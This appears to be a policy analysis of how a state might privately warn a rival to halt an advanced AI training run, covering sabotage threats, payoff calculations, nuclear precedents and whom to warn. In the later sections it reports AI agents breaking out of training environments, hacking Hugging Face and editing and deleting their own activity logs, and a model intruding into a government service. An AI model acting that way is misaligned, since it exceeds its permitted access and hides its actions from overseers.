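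This is a weak precedent for the adviser's problem because the war had already begun and the buildings were in third countries. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". It adds that planners will have to think harder about protection if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen enormous sites.

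### The meeting in Geneva

A warning of sabotage may be so indirect that the receiver has to decide whether it was a warning. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, at which American officials raised intrusions into the networks of ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. Washington attributed these to a Chinese hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon. The Chinese officials reportedly made indirect remarks linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as a tacit admission and a warning about what might happen if the United States became involved in a conflict over the island.

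Beijing has publicly denied responsibility for the intrusions, and the account comes from unnamed people. If it is accurate, the Chinese side had little to lose by hinting, because the Americans had already found the intruders. The Chinese side named no deadline or consequence. The threat was the access itself, since intruders in a water utility's network are hard to explain as ordinary espionage.

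The remarks may also have meant less than the Americans thought. A diplomat tired of complaints about hacking might bring up Taiwan as his own grievance, without instructions to threaten anyone. The receiver has to guess whether the foreign ministry speaks for the people who control the hackers, or even knows what they are doing.

A lab that had just found intruders would also struggle to interpret a foreign official's remark that large training runs are fragile. The official could be threatening sabotage or making conversation about a well-known engineering problem. The sender benefits from being able to deny making a threat, but the receiver cannot comply with a hint that contains no demand.

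### What analysts expect attackers to do

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers how the US government might respond to a Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stokes is a former national security official in the Obama administration. AGI generally means AI that matches human performance on a wide range of tasks. Stokes divides its arrival into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He notes that the phases might blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

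Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" because, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама*, states have to some extent come to accept them as normal conduct short of war. His last option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous one in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He also says bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. Dir.bg criticizes him for not working through how China would probably respond.

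Stokes recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and, separately, an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. His recommendations do not address whether Washington should warn Beijing before it intervenes, which matters for his estimate of retaliation. A government may choose not to retaliate for a cyberattack that resembles all the others, but it would find that harder if an envoy had announced the attack a month earlier and called the project a threat to national survival.

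*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might find it attractive to launch a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The abstract does not mention warning the rival before attacking.

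The second finding fits poorly with MAIM, whose supporters mostly worry that lagging states will attack the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the adviser should be more alarmed by a warning from a state that already has AGI. Such a state would know that the technology works and might be able to use it in the attack. It would also have little reason to settle for a pause, because its monopoly would be in danger again as soon as the lab restarted.

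*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that much depends on whether leaders believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND research that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could make preventive attacks more likely. The envoy's warning might have this effect on the adviser, who may not have thought of the lab's project as a route to world dominance until a foreign government described it as one.

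RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure on leaders to act, but might also discourage them from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. A private warning seems a natural choice for a government that is too worried to do nothing but not sure enough to attack. Such a government has another reason to wait if, as Stokes argues, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

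### How precautions can look like confirmation

The adviser will want to take precautions even if an attack seems unlikely. But the sender will be watching, and it already suspects the lab of something dangerous.

The mildest response is a higher state of alert. The government might station guards at the data centre and move air defences nearby. The adviser would consider this common sense, but the sender's satellite photographs would show a missile battery near the data centre of a company that claimed to be building commercial software. An analyst on the sender's side who had always said the project was military would feel vindicated.

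Dispersal, in which the lab copies its model to several sites and sends key researchers to work elsewhere, is harder to see and possibly more alarming. The sender may suspect that the lab is hiding the work in order to finish it. Damaging one site would no longer stop the project, so the sender may add more targets to its plans or act before the move is complete. The lab will also struggle to prove that it has stopped, because an inspector can confirm that one data centre is idle but cannot rule out a copy of the model running elsewhere.

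Analysts disagree about hardening, which means making the lab and its supporting infrastructure more difficult to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, advise against very heavy protection.

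Both sides may be right, because the effect of defences depends on when they are built. Defences already in place can persuade the sender of a warning that an attack would be pointless. But if the government that receives the warning starts building defences a week later, the sender can see that an attack would work now and may not work next year. If the sender was still undecided, it might then feel that it had to choose quickly.

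The adviser's government could also respond with a threat, for example that it will treat damage to the data centre as an attack on the country. This may well deter a sender that had expected only mild retaliation, but the sender could also take the strength of the reply as a measure of how much the project matters. Public reactions to Stokes's report show how quickly such exchanges can escalate. The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington, although Stokes was writing for a think tank and could not order a strike. Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss a threat from an official envoy.

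The most dangerous response is pre-emption, striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that secret cyberattacks could lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already compromised it. An adviser who has just discovered a spy in the lab will be very aware of this, and might want to disable the sender's cyber units before they can do anything else.

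A rough calculation suggests that striking first would rarely make sense. Suppose the receiver would suffer 100 units of harm in a war the sender starts, 80 in a war the receiver starts, and none in peace. Striking first makes war certain, so on these figures it is worthwhile only if the adviser thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%. If the lab has stored copies of its model safely elsewhere, reducing the harm from a war the sender starts to 85 while the other figures stay the same, the adviser would need to be more than 94% sure (80 divided by 85).

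The stored copies would therefore make the adviser less likely to strike first, although they may alarm the sender. The adviser could try to reduce that alarm by telling the envoy about the guards and the copying in advance, but this would reveal some of the defences to a possible attacker.

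## Why a warned project might stop, or speed up and hide

Whatever precautions the adviser takes, the lab still needs to know whether to keep training after the deadline. To answer that, the adviser has to consider how likely an attack is, what the country would lose by stopping, and whether stopping would make it safer.

### The choice as a formula

Suppose finishing the project is worth V to the warned country. If the lab stops, the country still has something worth W, such as its existing models and completed research. An attack would destroy V if the work continues or W if it stops, and in either case would cause further harm, H, such as deaths at the site or damage to the power grid. The chance of an attack is p if the work continues and q if it stops.

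On average, continuing is worth (1 − p)V − pH, and stopping is worth (1 − q)W − qH. Rearranging these shows that stopping is better when

(p − q)H > (1 − p)V − (1 − q)W

The left side is the harm the country can expect to avoid by stopping, and the right side is the value it can expect to give up.

The earlier worked example gives p, the chance of facing either type of attacker, and q, the chance of facing a committed one. Suppose also that V is 100, H is 50 and W is 20. All these numbers are invented, and the table uses the unrounded probabilities.

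| Situation | p | q | Harm avoided | Value given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 40% | 10% | 15 | 42 | Continue |
| Plain warning | 51% | 3% | 24 | 29 | Continue |
| Warning that gives up a secret | 81% | 3% | 39 | 0 | Stop |
| Plain warning plus a reciprocal pause (W = 50) | 51% | 3% | 24 | 0 | Stop |

The plain warning fails by a small margin. It would work if W were above 25 instead of 20, or H above 60 instead of 50. A modest offer could therefore work as well as a far more frightening threat, and it is probably less likely to start a war.

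The adviser's starting beliefs matter as much as the payoffs. With the sceptical beliefs from the earlier example, the lab should carry on even after the warning that reveals a secret (24 against 31). With the alarmed beliefs, it should stop even after the plain warning (33 against 7).

### When finishing early ends the danger

p is fixed in the formula, but the lab may be able to lower it by finishing before the sender is ready to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a side which can reach superintelligence before it is attacked can then prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry.

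Suppose rushing halves the chance of an attack before the project is finished but forces the lab to cut corners, so the result is worth 80 instead of 100. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Choice | After a plain warning | After a warning that gives up a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the normal pace | 23 | −21 |
| Rush | 47 | 28 |
| Stop | 18 | 18 |
| Stop, with a reciprocal pause | 47 | 47 |

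A warning that reveals a secret had been enough to stop the project, but now it makes the lab rush. Adding a reciprocal pause makes stopping the better choice again. After a plain warning, rushing and a reciprocal pause are almost equally good for the lab.

Rushing helps this much only if the lab is nearly finished. If it is a year from its goal and the deadline is in a month, working weekends won't get it there in time. The temptation to rush is strongest in the last few weeks before the lab finishes, which is also when the sender is most frightened and most likely to send an envoy. A sender that warns earlier is less likely to make the lab rush, but it will have less evidence that the project is dangerous.

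Mazarr's view of AI progress weakens the argument for haste. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, there may be no point at which the lab becomes safe. But a government that believes there is one may rush to reach it anyway.

Rushing also makes accidents more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing trades some safety for speed, which raises the risk that people lose control of the system. In the example, after the warning that gives up a secret, stopping would be better than rushing if cutting corners reduced the project's value below about 64. An adviser who takes loss of control seriously could easily put the value lower.

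The lab could hide instead of rushing. Delaney suggests that a country under attack might continue in hardened underground data centres, or use distributed training, which spreads the computation over many sites. He also notes that this would take a lot of time, effort and money, and might let the rival catch up. Hiding therefore partly conflicts with speeding up, so a lab that is weeks from finishing will probably stay where it is and work faster, while one with years to go has more reason to move.

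### Is sabotage any worse than stopping?

Mazarr is also one of the RAND critics who, with Rehman, objected that halting is about as bad for a country as being sabotaged. If they are right, H and W in the formula are both close to zero. Stopping avoids almost no extra harm and leaves the country with almost nothing, while continuing keeps some chance of success, so the lab should carry on even if it thinks an attack is 99% likely.

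This objection is strong if an attack would damage only the project and the demand is to give up AI altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival's programme. They would tie the threats to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so that the rival chooses safer ones. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, even if nobody attacked. If it ignored every demand for negotiation, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures.

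Their answer in effect makes W larger. A lab that gives up only fully autonomous research can still sell its products and let its human researchers work with AI assistance. If that is worth 60, the lab does better to stop even after a plain warning, with H at zero. The envoy's demand to halt a particular training run asks for more than giving up fully autonomous research but less than giving up AI, so the lab's response may depend on what it could train instead.

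David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that sabotage would destroy even the project itself. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. He points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. In the example, if an attack leaves half the project's value intact, continuing is slightly better (19 against 18), even after the warning that gives up a secret.

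Abecassis concludes that the sender would probably have to threaten assets beyond the project, such as infrastructure unrelated to AI. Strategists call this punishment, as opposed to denial, which only makes the unwanted action likely to fail. A threat of punishment raises H, which answers the RAND objection, but it also makes a wider war more likely. The threat may be less believable too, because the sender would also be risking that war.

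### Assurance and reciprocal pauses

The envoy's promise of matching restraint avoids this problem, because it makes stopping more attractive without making an attack worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why such a promise matters with a table of payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer neither racing to both racing. The two philosophers reject it as a description of AI, partly because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think and partly because each side can influence whether the other races.

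*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes things worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

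The promise works best when breaking it would do the receiver limited harm, because the adviser then needs less trust in the sender. Suppose the receiver ends up with 50 if the sender really pauses and nothing if it secretly carries on. After the plain warning, W has to be above 25, so the adviser has to think the sender is more likely than not to keep its word. If a broken promise would still leave the receiver with 20, a chance of about 17% that the sender will keep its word is enough.

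The two sides could limit the harm by starting small. Each could shut one site for a week, and they could then compare what they saw and agree on a longer pause. If the sender cheated, the receiver would lose a week and learn something useful about the sender. But a frightened sender may think it has few weeks to spare.

The receiver also needs to believe that it won't be attacked if it complies. After the warning that gives up a secret, stopping is the better choice until the adviser puts the chance of such an attack, q, at about 59%. After the plain warning with a reciprocal pause, the limit is about 27%. The attacks on Iran during negotiations are a reason to estimate q higher.

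Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough on their own. A sender that threatens to attack could hardly make this promise unconditionally, but it could promise not to attack any project that stays within agreed limits.

Such a promise would not remove the fear of how a rival might later use superintelligence. Delaney suggests that the United States could use its models' specifications, which set out how they should behave, to forbid them from helping to overthrow foreign governments and to require them to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such limits, or that anything it says beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. China would also need a way to confirm that the deployed model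 followed those rules.

### What exactly has to stop?

A warned project that wants to comply needs to know where the red line is. Abecassis argues that a good red line must be clear, rivals must be able to monitor it, and nobody should be able to reach the feared result without crossing it. He thinks fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late. There may be very little time between acceptable work, such as letting AI write software, and a system that gives one country a decisive advantage.

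An earlier red line has problems too. A model trained to be good at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous skills would be hard to separate from a ban on progress in general. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it much more capable after training, for example by connecting it to software tools. A lab may therefore not know whether it is about to cross the red line, and a foreign government will find it even harder to tell.

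Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line and that threats can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Laws also use words such as "reasonable" without exact definitions. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "AGI" is too vague.

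Their examples are mostly about deterrence, where vagueness can help because a cautious state will keep well away from the red line. Vagueness is much less helpful for compellence, because a lab that has already started training needs to know whether to switch off the chips, delete the partly trained model or just keep a person in charge of the research. The envoy also needs to say what the lab may do afterwards, because the lab could stop the named training run and start a slightly smaller one the next day.

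Abecassis would prefer red lines on things that are easier to watch, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These would make compliance easier to recognise, but they would also block a lot of harmless work. In the formula, the clearer demand lowers both q and W, so it may not make the receiver any more willing to stop.

### Proving that a project has stopped

A lab that can't prove it has complied gains little by complying. Suppose a conditional attacker recognises a genuine halt only half the time and otherwise attacks anyway. Then q after the plain warning rises from 3% to 27%. Even with the reciprocal pause, the harm avoided and the value given up are now both about 12, so the lab no longer has a clear reason to stop.

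A complete shutdown of one site is the easiest halt to verify, because satellites and electricity records could help show that its heat and power use had fallen. But many data centres also serve customers, and the owner will not want to cut them off. If the site stays open, an inspector has to work out whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions from the public, which may be hard to tell from outside.

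Inspectors could check records of what the chips did and rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the computation to see whether the results match. The chip location checks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help show that the lab hadn't moved the work elsewhere, although they would miss chips that nobody had registered. Neither method would stop a few researchers from testing new algorithms on a small number of computers.

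*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state would be threatening to punish a violation that it can't detect without the inspections. A private warning avoids some of this circularity if espionage has already found the training run, because the state can cite a known project when it asks for access, rather than demanding access to find out whether one exists.

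Some analysts reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a class of weapons to count and cap. It says the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

This is a good argument against expecting anyone to verify a general limit on a country's AI capabilities. It is weaker against a temporary halt to one enormous training run, because such a run needs thousands of chips, which are on the institute's list of inputs and are easier to count than ideas. It is less clear how long a halt would remain verifiable, since better algorithms may let a lab do the same training with fewer chips.

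### South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea

No known AI project has faced this choice, but several governments have had to decide what to do when the United States privately told them to give up nuclear work. The results varied widely.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. Seoul arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. During 1975 American officials pressed it to cancel the purchase. South Korea refused at first, but the Americans made clear that the wider security relationship and loans for a power reactor were at risk. They also offered more help with civilian nuclear energy. President Park Chung-hee gave up the plant in January 1976.

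He continued some related research more quietly. In 2004 South Korea admitted to international inspectors that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Even a successful warning may therefore stop the most visible part of a programme but leave much of the expertise in place.

Taiwan gave way more than once. In September 1976, after reports that it was secretly reprocessing fuel, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo assured the Americans that it would neither develop nuclear weapons nor reprocess. After finding more worrying signs, the United States demanded tighter limits in 1977, and Taiwan accepted them. But the work later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA source, fled to the United States. Washington then confronted Taipei, which shut down its research reactor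 for good. The CIA got Chang out before it used his information, which avoided the worst consequence of revealing a human source.

North Korea reacted very differently. In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew about a secret uranium enrichment programme. The Americans believed the North Koreans had admitted to it, but North Korea later denied having done so. Washington made the dispute public less than two weeks after the meeting, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil shipments they had been making under a 1994 agreement. In December North Korea expelled international inspectors and moved to restart its plutonium programme, which that agreement had frozen. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

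North Korea both sped up and hid. It produced plutonium fairly openly and kept working on enrichment in secret until 2010, when it showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. But it is hard to blame Kelly's message alone. North Korea had apparently been cheating on the agreement before he arrived, and it also had to consider the fuel cut-off and American preparations for war in Iraq.

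| Case | Dependence on the United States | Assurance if it complied | Checks on compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | High | Continued alliance and civilian help | Good for the plant, weaker for research | Gave up the plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | High | Continued support, but doubts about its future | Partial | Agreed to stop, later resumed |
| Taiwan, 1988 | High | Continued support | Much stronger after the reactor closed | Ended the programme |
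| North Korea, 2002 | Low | Weak | Good for plutonium, poor for enrichment | Restarted plutonium work |

### Why some gave way, and what carries over to China

The receiver's dependence on the sender fits these outcomes best. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection and for much of their nuclear industry. A threat to withdraw this help was believable because it required no attack. North Korea was losing only fuel oil and the prospect of better relations. Dependence isn't enough to stop a project if the sender also needs the receiver, as the United States needed Pakistan during the Afghan war.

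The two Taiwanese cases are useful because Taiwan was highly dependent both times. It broke the promise it made in the 1970s, and the programme ended for good only after the reactor closed. Verification may therefore be better at explaining why compliance lasts than why a government gives way. Assurance could also explain some of this. The United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended their defence treaty soon afterwards, which gave Taiwan a new reason to want its own weapons.

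With so few cases, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of dependence, assurance and verification. North Korea did badly on dependence and assurance, and partly on verification, so any of them could explain its refusal. The cases also come from a period when the sender was far stronger than the receiver.

Dependence was the factor that helped most in South Korea and Taiwan, but it applies least to the rivalry between the United States and China. Neither country protects the other, and each has spent years trying to rely on the other less. The United States could threaten to withhold advanced chips, but it already restricts them. China could threaten to cut off important minerals, but this would hurt many industries and might make Washington more determined to finish its project.

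Assurance applies better to AI, though it would have to take a different form. Washington could tell Seoul that it would keep its troops in South Korea, and Seoul could see them there. Beijing would have to believe that American labs had also slowed down and that the United States wouldn't use the pause to prepare an attack. Verification applies to AI too, but a model is much easier to copy than a reactor. A Chinese or American recipient is therefore more likely to agree to a mutual, limited halt that both sides can check than to obey a simple order backed by threats.

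### What happens in wargames

A wargame could test this directly by having one team tell another to halt. A brief search found no such game from 2025 or 2026, though several published exercises come close.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support.

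Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American work. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. The published summary mentions no message to Beijing demanding a halt. Still, if a government that received a warning reasoned the same way, its reaction might depend heavily on which of these groups the president listened to.

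Other games suggest that players often skip the warning. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams usually play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leading team from deploying a transformative AI. Abecassis has seen American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotage each other's projects in such exercises, including one based on the forecast *AI 2027*. The attacks slowed progress, but he had not yet seen them stop it.

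These games are weak evidence about real governments. The players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide how well sabotage works. Abecassis calls his experience a limited sample. But the games would be easy to adapt. The organisers could give the receiving team the envoy's message, offer a reciprocal pause in half the runs, and record whether the team stopped, rushed or moved its project elsewhere.

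## Whether to warn the government or the lab

So far the envoy has gone to a national security adviser. The envoy could instead have gone to the lab's chief executive, who could order the chips switched off the same afternoon. To choose between them, the sender has to consider who can stop the work, who will understand the technical claim, who can promise anything in return, who will keep the message quiet, and how each would interpret being approached.

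### Who can stop a training run

American labs showed in 2026 that they can stop training quickly if they want to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, bypassed the network restrictions in one of OpenAI's training runs. The company stopped that run, then paused other training in which its most capable models could use software tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, a few months before it postponed the main training of its next flagship model.

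These pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically easy, but weak evidence that a lab would stop for a foreign government. Both companies were worried about their own systems, and they decided for themselves what to pause and when to restart. A lab that gave in to a foreign demand would have less say over when it could restart, and its competitors at home might carry on.

The American government would find it harder to stop a run. In 2026 its clearest powers over AI concerned exports. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June, for example, limited who could use existing models but did not restrict what Anthropic could train next. The Los Angeles Times reported that parts of the Trump administration had come to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems over the summer. But a lab could begin a recursion without releasing anything,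 because the models doing the research could stay inside the lab.

The federal government came closer to supervising training in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large training runs. His order did not require them to get permission, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the adviser could not use it to force a lab to stop.

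A president could order a halt anyway and argue about the law later. Harry Truman did something similar in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same in June. An emergency order might therefore meet the envoy's deadline but not produce a lasting halt. Informal pressure could be faster, as Trump's phone call to the unnamed AI executive suggests, if his account is accurate.

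### What Beijing can order

China's published rules also focus on public release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for many public services, but they exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, so a Chinese official might not find a law against a particular training run either.

A Chinese AI company that depends on officials for licences, electricity and its founder's freedom to travel is unlikely to sue them for intervening in a training run. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised regulators. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

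Chinese labs are not simply government departments. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company with foreign shareholders. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies said the copying had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

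Chinese leaders may know less about a lab's plans than an American sender assumes. They would need time to find out, and ministries or local governments that had invested in the lab might argue on its behalf. Once they decided to act, though, the leaders could probably stop the training run much faster than Washington could.

### Who would understand the claim

The adviser may not know whether a model running its own research is alarming or routine, and the lab's engineers are better placed to judge. But labs do not always know what their systems are doing. In July 2026, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face told it, and the agents had edited and deleted their activity logs. If the adviser had asked OpenAI about its agents just before Hugging Face contacted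 it, the company might have answered honestly that nothing was wrong. This favours telling the lab, because an outsider can give it urgent information it lacks. However, Hugging Face was reporting damage to its own network, which is easier to believe than a foreign government's prediction about what a model will do.

A second incident shows how long such information can take to get from a lab to a government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that individual records were accessed. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

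OpenAI therefore told the Australian government between 10 and 40 days after finding out, depending on the date in August, and between 72 and 101 days after the intrusion itself. The envoy gave the adviser a month. A lab that took as long as OpenAI did to report a warning to its own government could use up most or all of that month.

A threatened lab would probably contact its own government faster than OpenAI contacted a foreign one. OpenAI was admitting its own mistake, so it had reasons to investigate first and perhaps to put off an embarrassing conversation. The lab would want its government's protection, though it might still spend a week deciding whether the threat was genuine.

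Reporting rules could shorten such delays. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify a government agency about incidents, and that the agency then help change their security and safety procedures. A California law that took effect in 2026 already gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. But under these rules the report would go to a lab's own authorities, who would still have to decide whether to tell a foreign government. The rules also apply to things that have already gone wrong, so they might not cover a threat from abroad.

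### Promises and secrecy

A lab can promise to stop its own training run, but not that its competitors will stop too or that its government won't take over the work and continue it elsewhere. It also can't accept the envoy's offer of matching restraint on its country's behalf, or hold the sender to that offer. If the sender cheated, the lab would have to ask its own government for help.

American executives would also have to consider the Logan Act, a 1799 law that forbids unauthorised citizens from negotiating with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. Prosecutors have brought only two cases under it and never won a conviction, so the legal risk is small. But a company's lawyers would still advise it to contact the US government before promising anything.

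Governments can negotiate, but their promises are reliable only to the extent that they control the labs. If Washington agreed to a halt and a court then allowed the lab to restart, Beijing might think it had been cheated. Beijing could probably enforce its own promise more easily, but an American sender would have more trouble checking whether Beijing had kept it.

Neither the government nor the lab is certain to keep the warning quiet. A chief executive would want to tell the board, the lawyers and the head of security, and some of them might tell others. Under rules from 2023, a company listed on an American exchange also has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general asks for a delay. If the date in the envoy's message helped the company discover a serious breach, investors could learn of the breach before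 the threat's deadline, though not necessarily of the threat itself.

Governments leak as well. The account of the Geneva meeting about Chinese hacking reached The Wall Street Journal within about four months. Beijing is usually better at keeping secrets.

### What a company would make of a foreign envoy

A national security adviser expects to hear from foreign governments, but a chief executive who gets a private visit from a foreign envoy will suspect a crime. Telling a company to give up something valuable or suffer harm sounds like extortion. If the envoy asks the executive not to tell anyone, the visit may look like an attempt to recruit them, since intelligence officers often begin with a small shared secret. If the envoy mainly talks about the dangers of AI, the company may suspect an influence campaign.

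A lab that receives a private warning will probably pass it to the security services. American companies with classified contracts have to report suspicious foreign contacts. China's counter-espionage law requires citizens and organisations to report spying, and a Chinese executive who didn't report an American approach would be taking a serious personal risk. A message meant only for the lab will therefore most likely reach the government within days, but through counter-intelligence officers, who may investigate it as a crime instead of considering the offer.

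Private contact with a Chinese envoy could expose an American AI executive to suspicions of spying. An executive who agreed to hear a warning in person might therefore want a witness in the room.

The company would also have to find out whether the warning really came from a government. Anyone can write a threatening email in the name of a foreign ministry, and a competitor or a prankster might. The adviser wouldn't have to confirm this if an ambassador asked for an appointment.

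### Israel's threats against German scientists

In 1962 and 1963, Israel tried threatening the people working on Egypt's rockets. Egypt had tested rockets in July 1962 that its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said could hit any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel. German scientists and engineers were helping to build the rockets, and the Israeli intelligence service, Mossad, set out to frighten these Germans into leaving.

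In September 1962 Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the programme, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the leading scientists, and another killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In February 1963 a gunman in southern Germany shot at and missed Hans Kleinwächter, who was working on the rockets' guidance.

Mossad also delivered warnings in person. On 2 March 1963 Joseph Ben-Gal, an Israeli agent, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked on the programme, met Heidi Goercke, the daughter of another guidance specialist, Paul Goercke, in a hotel in Basel. They told her that her father would be in danger if he did not leave Egypt. She had already gone to the police, who were watching the meeting, and Swiss officers arrested both men later that day. A court in Basel convicted them in June and sentenced them to two months in prison,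 which they had already served.

The arrests brought a secret campaign into the newspapers and set off a political crisis in Israel. Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, wanted to keep up the pressure and encouraged alarming press stories about the scientists. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, feared losing the support of West Germany, which was secretly supplying Israel with weapons. Harel resigned on 25 March, little more than three weeks after the meeting in Basel.

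Most of the Germans left Egypt over the next few years. Fear was probably part of the reason, but West Germany also encouraged them to come home by offering better jobs. Egypt was also short of money, and its engineers had not worked out how to guide the rockets, so it is hard to say how much the threats achieved. The job offers did less political damage, and they needed a government's help.

This comparison is extreme, because Mossad had already used bombs and the Goercke family had every reason to go to the police. A polite visit to a chief executive would be less frightening, but the executive could also call the police. If the story came out, the public would hear about a foreign state threatening citizens at work. Their government would find it harder to agree to a pause, even if it had privately begun to think one was sensible.

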